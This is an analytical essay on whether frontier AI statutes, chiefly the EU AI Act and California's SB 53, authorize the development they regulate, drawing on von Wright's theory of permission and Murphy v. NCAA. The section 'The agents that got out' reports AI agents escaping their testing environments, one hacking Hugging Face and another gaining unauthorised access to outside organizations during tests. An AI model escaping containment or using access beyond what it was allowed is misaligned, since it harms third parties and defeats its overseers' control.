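# Do Frontier AI Laws Authorize the Development They Regulate?

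## What it means for a law to authorize an activity

Frontier AI laws are statutes that place duties on the developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models. The main examples are the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The two American statutes define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computational operations, and a frontier developer as a company or person that trains one. Lawmakers passed all three laws after companies had begun to build such models. People disagree about whether the lawmakers decided, on behalf of the public, that frontier development can go ahead, or only attached duties to something companies were already doing.

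Few organizations can build a frontier model, and their number may shrink. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that if the cost of a training run grows to tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, start-ups, universities and open-source projects will drop out, leaving large technology companies, national governments, or a joint project of the United States and its allies. The leading American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, did not ask a legislature before they started, and no law required them to. When *60 Minutes* interviewed Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, in November 2025, Congress had passed no law requiring commercial developers to test their models for safety (CBS News, *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*). Amodei said he was deeply uncomfortable with a few companies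 and a few people making these decisions. When the interviewer, Anderson Cooper, asked who had elected him and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, Amodei replied, "No one. Honestly, no one" (Rogelberg 2025, *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*, Fortune).

The answer proves little by itself, since nobody elects bakery owners either and nobody objects to that. The question matters only if frontier AI needs more than the agreement of buyer and seller. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* gives the usual reason for thinking it does: the social changes from advanced AI may be profound enough to require democratic consent. If so, it matters a good deal whether the statutes now in force already provide that consent.

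### Two readings of the same vote

Suppose a legislature learns what frontier developers do, hears testimony that it may be dangerous, has the power to forbid it, and passes a law that sets conditions. On one reading, the legislature has chosen to allow the activity. Legislatures rarely give explicit permission. They regulate, and everyone understands that what they regulate may continue. A city council that sets a speed limit, for example, has accepted that cars may use the street. On this view, a vote for conditions also carries more weight than the earlier absence of law, because elected representatives cast it. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that law has special standing because the political community writes it. Companies that comply with conditions set by elected representatives are therefore, on this view, acting on the public's terms, and calling their work unauthorized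 ignores the legislature's vote.

On the opposite reading, the law regulates the activity without authorizing it, because companies would have trained the same models had the bill failed. The legislature attached duties to an activity already under way, and doing so need not imply approval. The United States, for example, taxes drug dealers' income without licensing them to deal. In *Corporations Constitute Intelligence*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026) describes a "political community deficit" in AI governance, meaning that no democratic body has the authority to settle the principles that govern how AI behaves. He was writing about the constitution that Anthropic drafted for its own models, but his complaint that people mistake transparency for legitimacy also applies to many statutes, since a law that makes a company publish its safety rules still leaves the company to write them.

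*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* partly supports the first reading, because it sets a demanding standard for authorship. In its central example, the public adopts rules for an AI model through public procedures, publishes them with reasons, and can later amend them. It allows that industry codes supervised by a regulator might be enough for private companies. A duty only to disclose would fall well short of both.

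The speed limit and the drug dealer's tax return support different conclusions about whether regulating an activity authorizes it, because other laws treat the two activities differently. Other laws provide for roads and license drivers, so the speed limit is part of a body of law that favours cars. The drug trade, by contrast, is a crime under another law. Before the first frontier AI statutes, the law neither supported frontier AI in this way nor made it a crime.

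### Weak and strong permission

In *The Analysis of Norms*, a chapter of his book *Norm and Action*, the Finnish philosopher G. H. von Wright (1963) called it a serious error to treat a permission as simply the absence of a prohibition, a common view he had once held himself. He rejected it because nobody can list every possible act in advance. New kinds of act become possible as people acquire new skills. In his example, nobody could get drunk before someone had discovered how to distil alcohol. A lawgiver may then consider whether to order, permit or forbid the new act, but until the lawgiver does, the act lies outside the rules.

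An act has weak permission if no rule forbids it. It has strong permission if it is also "subject to norm", which means, roughly, that the authority has considered the act and decided to permit it. Only strong permission is itself a rule. *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (2020), a paper in the logic of obligation, gives the example of a set of rules that allows both having a cat and not having one, but doesn't mention bobcats. Under these rules, having a cat has strong permission and having a bobcat has only weak permission. Formally, an act has strong permission when the rules imply that it is permitted, and weak permission when they do not imply that it is prohibited.

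Training a frontier model began as an activity that no law specifically addressed. Suppose a legislature then requires anyone who trains such a model to publish a report on it. This rule requires publication, but it doesn't imply that the training is permitted or forbidden. For the same reason, a tax on drug income is consistent with a ban on drugs. Von Wright wrote that an authority need not be aware of having permitted an act, because the permission may follow logically from other rules it has issued. But deriving a permission to train from a reporting duty requires a further premise, such as the political claim that the legislature would have forbidden the training if it had disapproved, which can be false.

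*Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (2012) reports that Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin argued that there is only one prescriptive sense of permission, and that "weak" and "strong" describe how an act came to be permitted within a system of rules. This seems right for an engineer about to start a training run, since no one may punish her whether her permission is weak or strong. The objection does not undermine this inquiry, because the dispute is over how frontier development came to be permitted and whether anybody decided to permit it.

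Strong permissions also vary in what they give the holder. In the lowest degree, which von Wright called toleration, the authority undertakes not to interfere with the act but does not stop others from interfering. If the authority also forbids others to hinder the act, the holder has a right. If it orders others to make the act possible, the holder has a claim. A constitutional "right to work" does nothing for someone who cannot find a job unless it is a claim in this sense. A legislature that declines to ban frontier training tolerates it at most, but one that also stops cities from banning it has given developers a right.

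Von Wright called a legal system closed if it has a general rule that whatever is not forbidden is permitted. Such a rule covers even acts that nobody has yet imagined, so in a closed system frontier training would have had a strong permission before anyone knew how to do it. It would be odd to call that a decision about frontier AI. Even a strong permission can therefore fall short of authorization in the sense that matters for democracy, which is a decision, by a body that could have refused, to let a particular activity go ahead.

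### A quarrel over the word "authorize"

The meaning of "authorize" was central to the litigation that ended in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (2018). A 1992 federal statute made it unlawful for a state to "authorize" sports betting. In 2012, New Jersey's legislature openly legalized such betting at the state's casinos and racetracks. The sports leagues sued and won, but the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, remarked that repealing a ban would not amount to authorizing anything, because the right to do what no law prohibits comes from the people, not the state.

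In response, New Jersey partly repealed its ban in 2014. The repeal covered only bets placed by people aged 21 or over at a racetrack or an Atlantic City casino, and it excluded bets on New Jersey college teams and on college events held in the state. The legislature declared that the act should not be interpreted as authorizing sports gambling. The leagues sued and won again. The Third Circuit called its earlier remarks on repeal and authorization "too facile" and held that the new law authorized sports gambling, despite the declaration, because it steered betting to particular places and operators. The court declined to say how complete a repeal would have to be to avoid counting as authorization.

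Although New Jersey's own statute denied that it was authorizing anything, the state argued before the Supreme Court that every repeal of a ban authorizes the banned activity, because one accepted meaning of "authorize" is "permit". This reading helped the state because it meant that the federal statute ordered states to keep bans they no longer wanted, and the Constitution does not let Congress give orders to state legislatures. The leagues answered that to authorize is to empower, or give someone a right or authority to act, and that New Jersey's selective repeal did this but a complete repeal would not. Seven justices sided with New Jersey. They reasoned that nearly every state banned all sports betting when Congress passed the federal statute, and that lifting a ban against that background both permits the activity and empowers the people who are now free to engage in it.

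The limit the justices put on this reasoning matters more for frontier AI than the result does. Justice Alito wrote for the Court that authorization "makes sense only against a backdrop of prohibition or regulation". No one would claim that a state authorizes its residents to brush their teeth or sing in the shower. People speak of authorization, he added, only where the activity would otherwise be restricted. No legislature had banned the training of large models before the first frontier statutes, so those statutes removed no restriction, and on this test they seem only to impose duties on an activity that was already legal. The words "or regulation" give some support to the view that the statutes do authorize development. Once a state has regulated an activity, the backdrop exists, and one might say that a developer who meets every duty is acting under the law in a way that a person singing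 in the shower is not. The opinion does not settle the point, because the justices were interpreting one word in one federal statute, against a history of near-universal bans that frontier AI does not share.

### Authorization and the two kinds of legitimacy

A legislature can authorize an activity without settling whether anyone ought to do it. In *Legitimacy and the Constitution*, the constitutional scholar Richard Fallon (2005) distinguished legal, sociological and moral legitimacy. Legal authorization is a matter of legal legitimacy. Moral legitimacy, which Legal Theory Lexicon's *Legitimacy* (2005) calls "normative", concerns whether those who hold power exercise it rightfully. Sociological legitimacy concerns whether the people subject to that power believe they do. *Originalism and Legitimacy*, an essay on one of Fallon's books, notes that one can report this belief without sharing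 it. An anthropologist, for example, may record that a people accepts its king even if she thinks he is a tyrant.

Legal authorization, moral justification and public acceptance can each exist without the others. In 1850 Congress gave slaveholders full legal authority to seize people who had escaped to free states, though doing so was wholly wrong. New Jersey voters approved a constitutional amendment in 2011 to let the legislature legalize sports betting, so the practice had a fair measure of public acceptance there, but federal law denied it legal authorization for another seven years. A frontier developer could be in the reverse position, with every permit it needs but without the public's trust. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* raises a worry about corporate projects that a permit alone does not answer: a private actor makes large decisions that could affect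 all of humanity, with little guarantee of sharing the benefits broadly.

Legal authorization still has a value of its own because it lets voters know whom to blame. The U.S. Supreme Court made this point in *Murphy*, explaining that voters who dislike a regulation's effects know who is responsible when Congress regulates directly, but that responsibility is less clear when Congress makes the states regulate. Similarly, legislators who authorized frontier development must answer for the consequences at the next election, while those who only attached duties to it can reply that they never chose the development itself.

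### Five questions to ask of a law

No single feature of a statute settles whether it authorizes. The following questions pick out the features that bear on it.

1. **What is the default rule?** This is what the law provides before anyone files, applies or complies: either the activity is lawful or it is not. *Murphy* makes the default central, since lifting a restriction is the clearest way to authorize.

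2. **Could any official refuse?** A licence is an official consent without which the activity is unlawful, and an official can withhold it. A registration is a filing that the authority does not judge on the merits. From the outside both look like paperwork that a company completes before it starts.

3. **Does the law protect the activity from other governments' bans or from lawsuits?** Such protection turns toleration into a right in von Wright's sense. Preemption, where a higher level of government displaces the laws of a lower one, is the usual means. The justices in *Murphy* described how it works: when Congress deregulated the airlines and barred states from regulating fares and routes, it gave the airlines a federal right to operate subject only to federal constraints. A safe harbor does similar work against lawsuits, by shielding conduct that one law permits from attack under another,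 more general one. A savings clause does the opposite and leaves other duties and remedies intact.

4. **Was refusal a live option when the legislature voted?** A vote for conditions shows a choice to allow only if the members could have chosen otherwise and knew it. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026), a study of how AI companies picture the future, argues that the public essays of their chief executives present the development of artificial general intelligence as historically and morally inevitable. A legislator who had absorbed that picture would vote on the terms of development and never on development. Essays by executives cannot show what legislators believed, of course, so the evidence has to come from the bills, the debates and the alternatives that members had before them.

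5. **What did the legislature say it was deciding?** Findings, statements of purpose and disclaimers are evidence of intent. New Jersey's disclaimer of 2014 shows how far to trust them, since neither the Third Circuit nor the Supreme Court let it decide the case.

### One training run under four statutes

Suppose a company in an American state plans to start training a frontier model on Monday. Its computers stand in a city whose council has just voted to ban such training within the city limits. The state legislature has passed exactly one sentence on the subject, in one of four versions:

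- *Report*: "Whoever trains a frontier model shall publish a report on its risks."
- *Filing*: "No one shall develop a frontier model without first filing a notice with the state AI office."
- *Licence*: "No one shall train a frontier model without a licence, which the office shall grant if it finds the training safe."
- *Permission*: "Any person may develop a frontier model, and any local law forbidding it is void."

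| | Report | Filing | Licence | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default rule | Lawful | Unlawful until the company files | Unlawful until the office consents | Lawful, in express words |
| Could an official refuse? | No | No | Yes | No |
| Protection from bans and lawsuits | None | None | None in the text | Against local bans only |
| Was refusal a live option? | The text gives no sign | The text gives no sign | Yes, for each run | Yes, for cities; the state's own debate may show more |
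| What the legislature said it was deciding | That developers must disclose | That developers must identify themselves | That safe training may go ahead | That development may go ahead |

Under the reporting statute, state law lets the company start training on Monday, but the company must publish a document. The city's ban still applies and may stop the run. Under state law, training has the same weak permission it had before the statute. Anyone who thinks the legislature authorized the run must show from the legislative record that members considered a ban and rejected it, because the statute's wording does not show this.

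Under the filing statute, the office that receives a company's notice does not review the training run and could not have stopped it. If any body decided that the run may go ahead, it was the legislature, which did so for every future filer at once. The company may still think it has obtained something from the state, because training without a notice is now unlawful, and that resembles the backdrop of restriction required under *Murphy*.

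When a law requires a licence, an official can refuse the training run. The company has to wait for a decision, perhaps long past Monday. If the office consents, it has approved this particular run on a stated ground. The decision covers only that ground, so an office that finds the training safe has not considered whether the model will put people out of work or whether one company should hold so much power. The sentence also doesn't specify whether the licence overrides the city's ban or defeats a suit by a neighbour who claims the run endangers her, so a court would have to infer the answer.

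Under the fourth statute, the company can start on Monday, and the city council cannot stop it. The company has the strongest permission of the four, a right in von Wright's sense against local government, but this doesn't protect it from lawsuits or a ban by Congress. The legislature has expressly declared that development may proceed, and has also arranged that no public official will examine this run, or any other, before it begins.

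## The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models

The European Union's law is the oldest of the three. The *Artificial Intelligence Act* (European Parliament and Council, Regulation 2024/1689) entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Because it is a regulation, it binds companies in all 27 member states without a vote in any national parliament. Most of the Act covers AI systems, meaning finished software such as a program that ranks job applicants. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of distinct tasks and on which other companies build their systems.

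Nobody needs a licence to train a general-purpose model or to sell it in Europe. The company that sells it, which the Act calls the provider, must meet a list of duties, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, can intervene later. These rules seem to regulate the models without authorizing them. But the Act also limits what member states may forbid, which goes further than tolerating an activity. However, it excludes most work done before a product reaches the market, so legislators may never have considered the question of development.

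### What providers owe

Every provider of a general-purpose model must document how it trained and tested the model and give the companies that build on the model the information they need. It must also adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) notes. A provider from outside the Union must appoint a representative inside it before selling there.

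Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act defines this as a risk specific to the most capable models that has a significant impact on the Union market, because the models reach so many people or because they may harm public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Article 51 presumes that a model is this capable once its training has used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the California and New York statutes. The Commission can change the Act's threshold, and it can designate a model below it as having systemic risk.

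A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets this threshold or the provider learns that it will. Companies reserve computing power for large training runs well ahead, so they may have to give notice before the run ends. A provider may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite meeting the threshold, and the Commission may reject that argument. The Commission's decision only settles which duties apply. The notice registers the model, and the provider can continue training whatever the Commission decides.

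Under Article 55, the provider of such a model must evaluate it, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The provider must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, secure the model and its hardware against attack, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models.

The Act doesn't specify how much mitigation is enough. Article 55 (amended text in Eduverse, *General-purpose AI models*) lets a provider rely on a code of practice until the EU publishes a formal standard. A provider that follows neither must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the code. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that signatories commit to reassess risks after serious incidents and to add safeguards when the risks are no longer acceptable. Each company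 is the first to judge whether its own model's risks are acceptable. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarizes an open letter to EU leaders, which complains that the most demanding obligations depend on what providers declare about themselves and asks the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

### What the Commission can do about a dangerous model

Article 93, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures*, is the Act's strongest tool. It lets the Commission request that a provider comply with its duties, or that it mitigate a risk when an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. The Commission can also request that the provider restrict the supply of the model, withdraw it or recall it. If a provider refuses such a request, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

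The Commission's power to withdraw a model from the market is close to a power to refuse it, which gives some support to the view that the Act authorizes the frontier models that stay on sale in Europe. But a model's continued sale is weak evidence of consent, because the Commission need not have examined the model to leave it alone. A licence applicant has to convince the licensing office, whereas under Article 93 the Commission has to find grounds to act, usually against a model that people already use.

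The power over supply also applies only within the Union market, so a company that withdraws a model from Europe may still train it in California and sell it in Japan. Requests for mitigation might affect more of a company's work. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin whom Soares interviewed, thinks regulators should clarify which measures they could require, and suggests these might include restricting internet access until a provider has fixed its safety problems.

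The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission's powers to investigate, correct and fine began only a year later (Tech Policy Press). Just before then, The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reported that the responsible unit had 36 people. The Commission first used its powers in late August 2026, when it demanded information from leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright (Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). Soares writes that the Commission has also acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a report the Act required about a May incident, in which models got out of their testing environment and interacted with RubyGems, a software package host. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that by early December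 the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic over other incidents. Publicly, a spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package meant to simplify compliance. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as hiring software, to December 2027 at the earliest. It also gave the AI Office new enforcement powers and banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. It kept the Act's approach to general-purpose models. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which marks the changes, shows that the Act still lays down harmonised rules for "the placing on the market" of such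 models. The case for authorization depends on the word "harmonised", which has a specific legal meaning.

### How a European law can cancel a national ban

The EU may legislate only where its treaties give it the power to. The Act rests mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows the EU to harmonise national laws so that the internal market works. Without a common rule, Italy and Sweden could each write their own rules for AI, and a company might have to build a separate product for each country, which would hinder trade.

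A common EU rule can set a minimum, which lets each country be stricter, or a maximum, which prevents countries from demanding more than the EU does within the field the rule covers. Lawyers call the second kind maximum harmonisation. EU law takes precedence over national law, so a judge who finds that an Austrian statute exceeds the maximum must set it aside in the case before her, without waiting for the Austrian parliament to repeal it.

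Recital 1 of the Act, reproduced in Springlex (2024), suggests that the Act sets a maximum for national rules. It says the Act ensures free movement across borders and so prevents member states from restricting "the development, marketing and use of AI systems" unless the Act explicitly authorises them to. The Act does authorise some restrictions. For example, member states may pass laws that better protect workers against their employers' use of AI, and they may limit police use of facial recognition more tightly than the Act does. Lawmakers would hardly have needed to grant these permissions if member states were already free to go further.

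In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), the legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius pointed out that the draft covered a very wide range of software but placed substantial duties on only a small part of it. They warned that if maximum harmonisation applied to everything within the draft's scope, member states could lose the power to regulate the rest, even though the EU had chosen not to regulate it either.

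The strongest argument that the Act authorizes something is that a provider able to defeat a national ban in court has a right in von Wright's sense. The provider has that right against 27 governments, which is much more than California gives developers against its cities and counties.

The right has limits. Under Article 114, a country may ask the Commission to let it keep a stricter rule for reasons such as public security or health. It may ask to introduce a new one only if it has new scientific evidence about the environment or the working environment and the problem is specific to that country. The Act also leaves national security to the member states.

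Complying with the Act also doesn't protect a provider from other European laws. The Act leaves data protection law untouched, and in 2023 Italy's data protection authority used that law to block ChatGPT for about a month. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, pointed Soares to the Product Liability Directive, under which a manufacturer may argue that a product left its control against its will. The AI Act doesn't declare the provider's conduct lawful, so it doesn't settle whether that argument should be accepted when the product is an AI agent.

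### Whether the protection covers models

Recital 1 mentions AI systems but not models. The Act distinguishes the two elsewhere. A model becomes part of a system once someone adds further components, such as an interface, so a model without them falls outside the wording of recital 1. The European Commission explains in its guidance on AI agents that an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and also count as a system, so the rules for models and the rules for systems both apply to it.

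The sentence was already in the Commission's proposal of April 2021, which had no rules for general-purpose models, so its drafters can't have meant it to protect models from national bans under those rules. The negotiators who later added the chapter on general-purpose models did not add the word "models" to the sentence.

Suppose the Austrian parliament bans the sale of any model whose training used more than 10^25 operations, and a provider that has met all its duties asks a court to set the ban aside. The provider would do better to rely on the Act's articles than on recital 1, because recitals help judges interpret a law but don't bind them, and recital 1 is about systems rather than models. The EU has laid down harmonised conditions for selling general-purpose models, and the Act gives the Commission alone the power to enforce them. Austria would be adding a condition that no large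 model could meet. Its ban would also keep out every system built on such a model, and recital 1 does protect those systems.

Austria could reply that a few articles on documentation and risk aren't a complete code for such models, and that national governments can still regulate what they leave out. This argument has some force as a defense of a modest extra duty, but much less as a defense of a total ban on products that European law allows companies to sell on stated terms. The provider would probably win a challenge to such a ban. The Act therefore probably gives providers a strong permission to sell models that other governments have to respect.

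### Development before the market

If Austria banned the training of such models on its territory but not their sale, the law would be easier to defend legally. Article 2(8), which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces, excludes research, testing and development from the Act before a system or model is placed on the market or put into service. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model similarly excludes models that companies use for research, development or prototyping before selling them. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 25*, the reasons are that the Act should support innovation, respect freedom of science and not undermine research and development.

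The provider would certainly quote the word "development" in Recital 1, but a recital can't extend a law to an activity that one of its articles excludes. The provider might then argue that the exclusion was a decision to keep research free everywhere in Europe, but that infers a lot from an exclusion. When a law doesn't apply to an activity, other laws usually still govern it, and Article 2(8) itself requires researchers to obey other Union law. The AI Act would therefore probably not prevent Austria's ban, though Austria would still have to satisfy the treaty rules on free movement of services and freedom of establishment, and show that the ban was a proportionate way to protect something like public security.

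This is the main difficulty with the claim that the Act authorized frontier development, because lawmakers can't have approved training through a law that does not apply to it. Even Article 5, which bans certain AI systems from sale, service or use, does not ban anyone from developing them. The 2026 amendment bans systems that produce abusive images, but according to its recitals, the ban should not prevent providers from developing the technical capability to generate or manipulate images. If lawmakers left development alone even there, their silence about the development of frontier models is little evidence of whether they approved of it.

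The Commission reads the Act more broadly. It told Soares that providers of advanced models must assess and mitigate systemic risk "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Article 55 gives this view some support, because it requires providers to deal with risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. One way to reconcile this view with Article 2(8) is to say that a company that sells a model must be able to show that it managed the risks from the beginning. A company that trains a model but never supplies or uses it in a way the Act covers would have no such duties.

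### The agents that got out

In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organizations during tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office, which judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the first requests to providers of the most advanced models included a question about whether the models run in environments they cannot break out of.

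Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) made the legal dispute public. The companies had been testing, which Article 2(8) excludes from the Act. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarizes what lawyers and officials told Euronews. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, said that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thought it a stretch to claim that an agent that escapes during development has been put into service by the company, and said the Act's drafters never envisaged such escapes.

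A Commission official, speaking anonymously, conceded that "We won't enforce in the testing phase," but argued that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the incident affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares the case to a virus that escapes from a laboratory.

Scannell's reading more closely fits the ordinary meaning of the words. Placing a model on the market means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, and OpenAI supplied nothing to Hugging Face. The Act does cover "testing in real world conditions", but it defines this as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, and a break-in bears little resemblance to that. Gori also told Soares that the Act is product legislation, and that experts disagree about what the AI Office may do about a model its developer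 has not yet released.

The Commission has a better route, which is to look at how companies use their unreleased models. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) points out that, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, a research model available only inside the company had the broadest confirmed role. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* describes Commission guidelines that count some internal use as placing a model on the market. A model used only in-house can qualify if the company could not serve its customers without the process that uses it, or if that process affects people's rights in the EU. An unreleased model may therefore fall under the Act if engineers rely on it to build a product that Europeans buy.

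*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) finds four ways to read Article 2(1), which sets the Act's scope, as covering internal use. It also considers counterarguments based on Article 2(6), which exempts pure scientific research, and Article 2(8). As models get better at helping to build their successors, research becomes harder to distinguish from production, so applying the Act to internal use could cover more of a frontier developer's daily work.

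The Act would not authorize frontier development under either outcome. If the lawyers are right that testing lies outside the Act, a company can't claim that the Act approved its testing. If the Commission is right, the Act imposes duties on a company whose experiments affect the European market, but it doesn't address whether the company should run them, just as a government that punishes a laboratory for leaking a virus hasn't thereby decided that the laboratory should exist.

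### Who decided, and between what

The rules for general-purpose models entered the Act late. The 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by their intended purpose, and a model with many uses has no single intended purpose. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, addressed this problem first. Its position of 6 December 2022 would have applied adapted versions of the high-risk rules to general-purpose systems that customers might use for high-risk purposes. OpenAI had released ChatGPT the week before. Parliament's position of 14 June 2023 added separate duties for what it called foundation models.

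In November 2023, late in the negotiations, France, Germany and Italy objected to binding rules for the models themselves and proposed codes of conduct instead. The negotiators reached an informal agreement on 9 December, with light duties for all general-purpose models and heavier ones for those with systemic risk. Parliament approved the Act on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, and the Council approved it on 21 May, according to European Sources Online.

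The democratic procedure was respectable. Elected members and national governments argued about general-purpose models for two years, then approved the rules by a large majority. But they were arguing about how strict the duties should be, with options ranging from voluntary codes to binding rules. Neither the Commission's proposal nor the positions of the Council and Parliament included a ban on training or selling these models. Members of Parliament tabled more than 3,000 amendments in committee, and one of them may have asked for a ban, but Parliament did not take any such demand into the negotiations.

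The EU's lawmakers could have banned general-purpose models from sale. Article 5 of the Act already prohibited social scoring and several other uses of AI, and Parliament had fought for a longer list. The treaty power to harmonise the internal market can also support a sales ban, as the EU's Court of Justice confirmed in 2004 when it upheld a ban on selling most tobacco for oral use.

There is also some evidence that members of Parliament knew refusal was possible. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. The next month, a group of members working on the Act replied with their own letter. They shared some of the institute's concerns, disagreed with its more alarmist statements, and promised rules to steer the development of very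 powerful AI. Their reply is the closest thing in the Act's history to a deliberate decision that development should continue. It carries limited weight because about a dozen members signed it and Parliament never voted on a pause.

The Act also aims to promote the uptake of "human centric and trustworthy" AI, and the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* begins its explanation of the model rules with AI's huge potential benefits. The EU clearly does not disapprove of general-purpose models as such. But welcoming a technology's benefits is different from deciding that companies may build ever more capable versions of it, and a legislator who voted for the Act could sincerely have believed that decision was still to come.

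Parliament had another opportunity in 2026, when the omnibus reopened the list of prohibited practices. It added bans on abusive images but none on frontier models. However, Parliament adopted its position on 16 June, according to the European Parliament's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), and OpenAI didn't disclose the attack on Hugging Face until July, so members couldn't have considered it.

By September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic had called for a pause so that safety research could catch up, and Sam Altman of OpenAI was among those who backed the idea. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said she would bring the leading AI companies together to discuss how to "pace" the technology. Soares reports that when journalists asked about Amodei's proposal, a Commission spokesperson replied that the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. Brando Benifei, who led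 Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the AI Office has the legal powers it needs but lacks political backing, resources and expertise. He wanted clearer rules and fines that deter irresponsible conduct, rather than a ban on research.

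## California's SB 53

In 2024, California's legislature passed a ban on dangerous models that covered only their release and use, and the governor vetoed it. SB 53 followed a year later without a ban. If setting conditions on an activity when a ban was possible ever amounts to permitting it, it should here, because these legislators had already shown they were willing to pass a ban. European lawmakers never voted on whether to ban frontier models.

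### The ban that the governor vetoed

Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced the earlier bill, SB 1047, in February 2024. AGORA, an archive of AI laws and bills, reproduces the text in *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). The bill covered models whose training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. If there was "an unreasonable risk" that such a model would cause or materially enable a critical harm, its developer could not release it or use it for anything except training, evaluation and complying with the law. Critical harms included mass casualties from a biological weapon and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage.

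The bill would not have required a developer to get a licence or anyone's consent before releasing a model. The developer would have judged for itself whether the model's risk was reasonable, and after release would have had 30 days to send the state's Attorney General a signed statement of compliance. The Attorney General could have asked a court to stop a release he thought unlawful. The bill would also have created a Board of Frontier Models to approve audit rules, guidance and the thresholds for coverage, but the board would have had no power over any particular model.

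The ban had an exception for training, so a company could have built a model that was too dangerous to release and kept it for testing. Before training started, the company would have had to protect the model against theft, be able to shut down both the model and the training run, and adopt a written safety protocol. So even the stricter bill set conditions on development and applied its prohibition only to what came afterwards.

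The Senate passed SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1 in May 2024, according to Bustamante (2024), in *[US] California Governor vetoes AI safety bill*. Wiener then amended it on the industry's advice. In August the Assembly passed the new version by 48 to 16, and the Senate approved it by 30 to 9.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He argued that it could therefore give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it held large systems to strict standards even for basic functions, whether or not they were used in risky settings. But he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, and wrote that "Safety protocols must be adopted."

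In his message, Newsom described the bill as a set of safeguards and policies plus a new board, and did not mention the ban on releasing dangerous models. So nothing in the message suggests he thought a company should be free to release a model with an unreasonable risk of mass casualties, and he probably did not think that.

### What SB 53 requires

After the veto, Newsom asked the experts Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to lead a working group on frontier models. Meanwhile, Wiener introduced SB 53, which at first dealt with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. The Senate passed that version 37 to 0 in May 2025. The working group reported in June, and in July Wiener added disclosure requirements based on its recommendations.

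The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) puts its main duty on "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenues above $500 million. Each must write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework". The framework must cover ten matters, including how the company decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what mitigations it applies and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model that helps someone make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

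A frontier developer must also publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new model. Smaller companies need only provide basic product information, such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and a way to contact the developer. Large companies must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results. Because the report can be published with the model, no one outside the company has to see it before the release.

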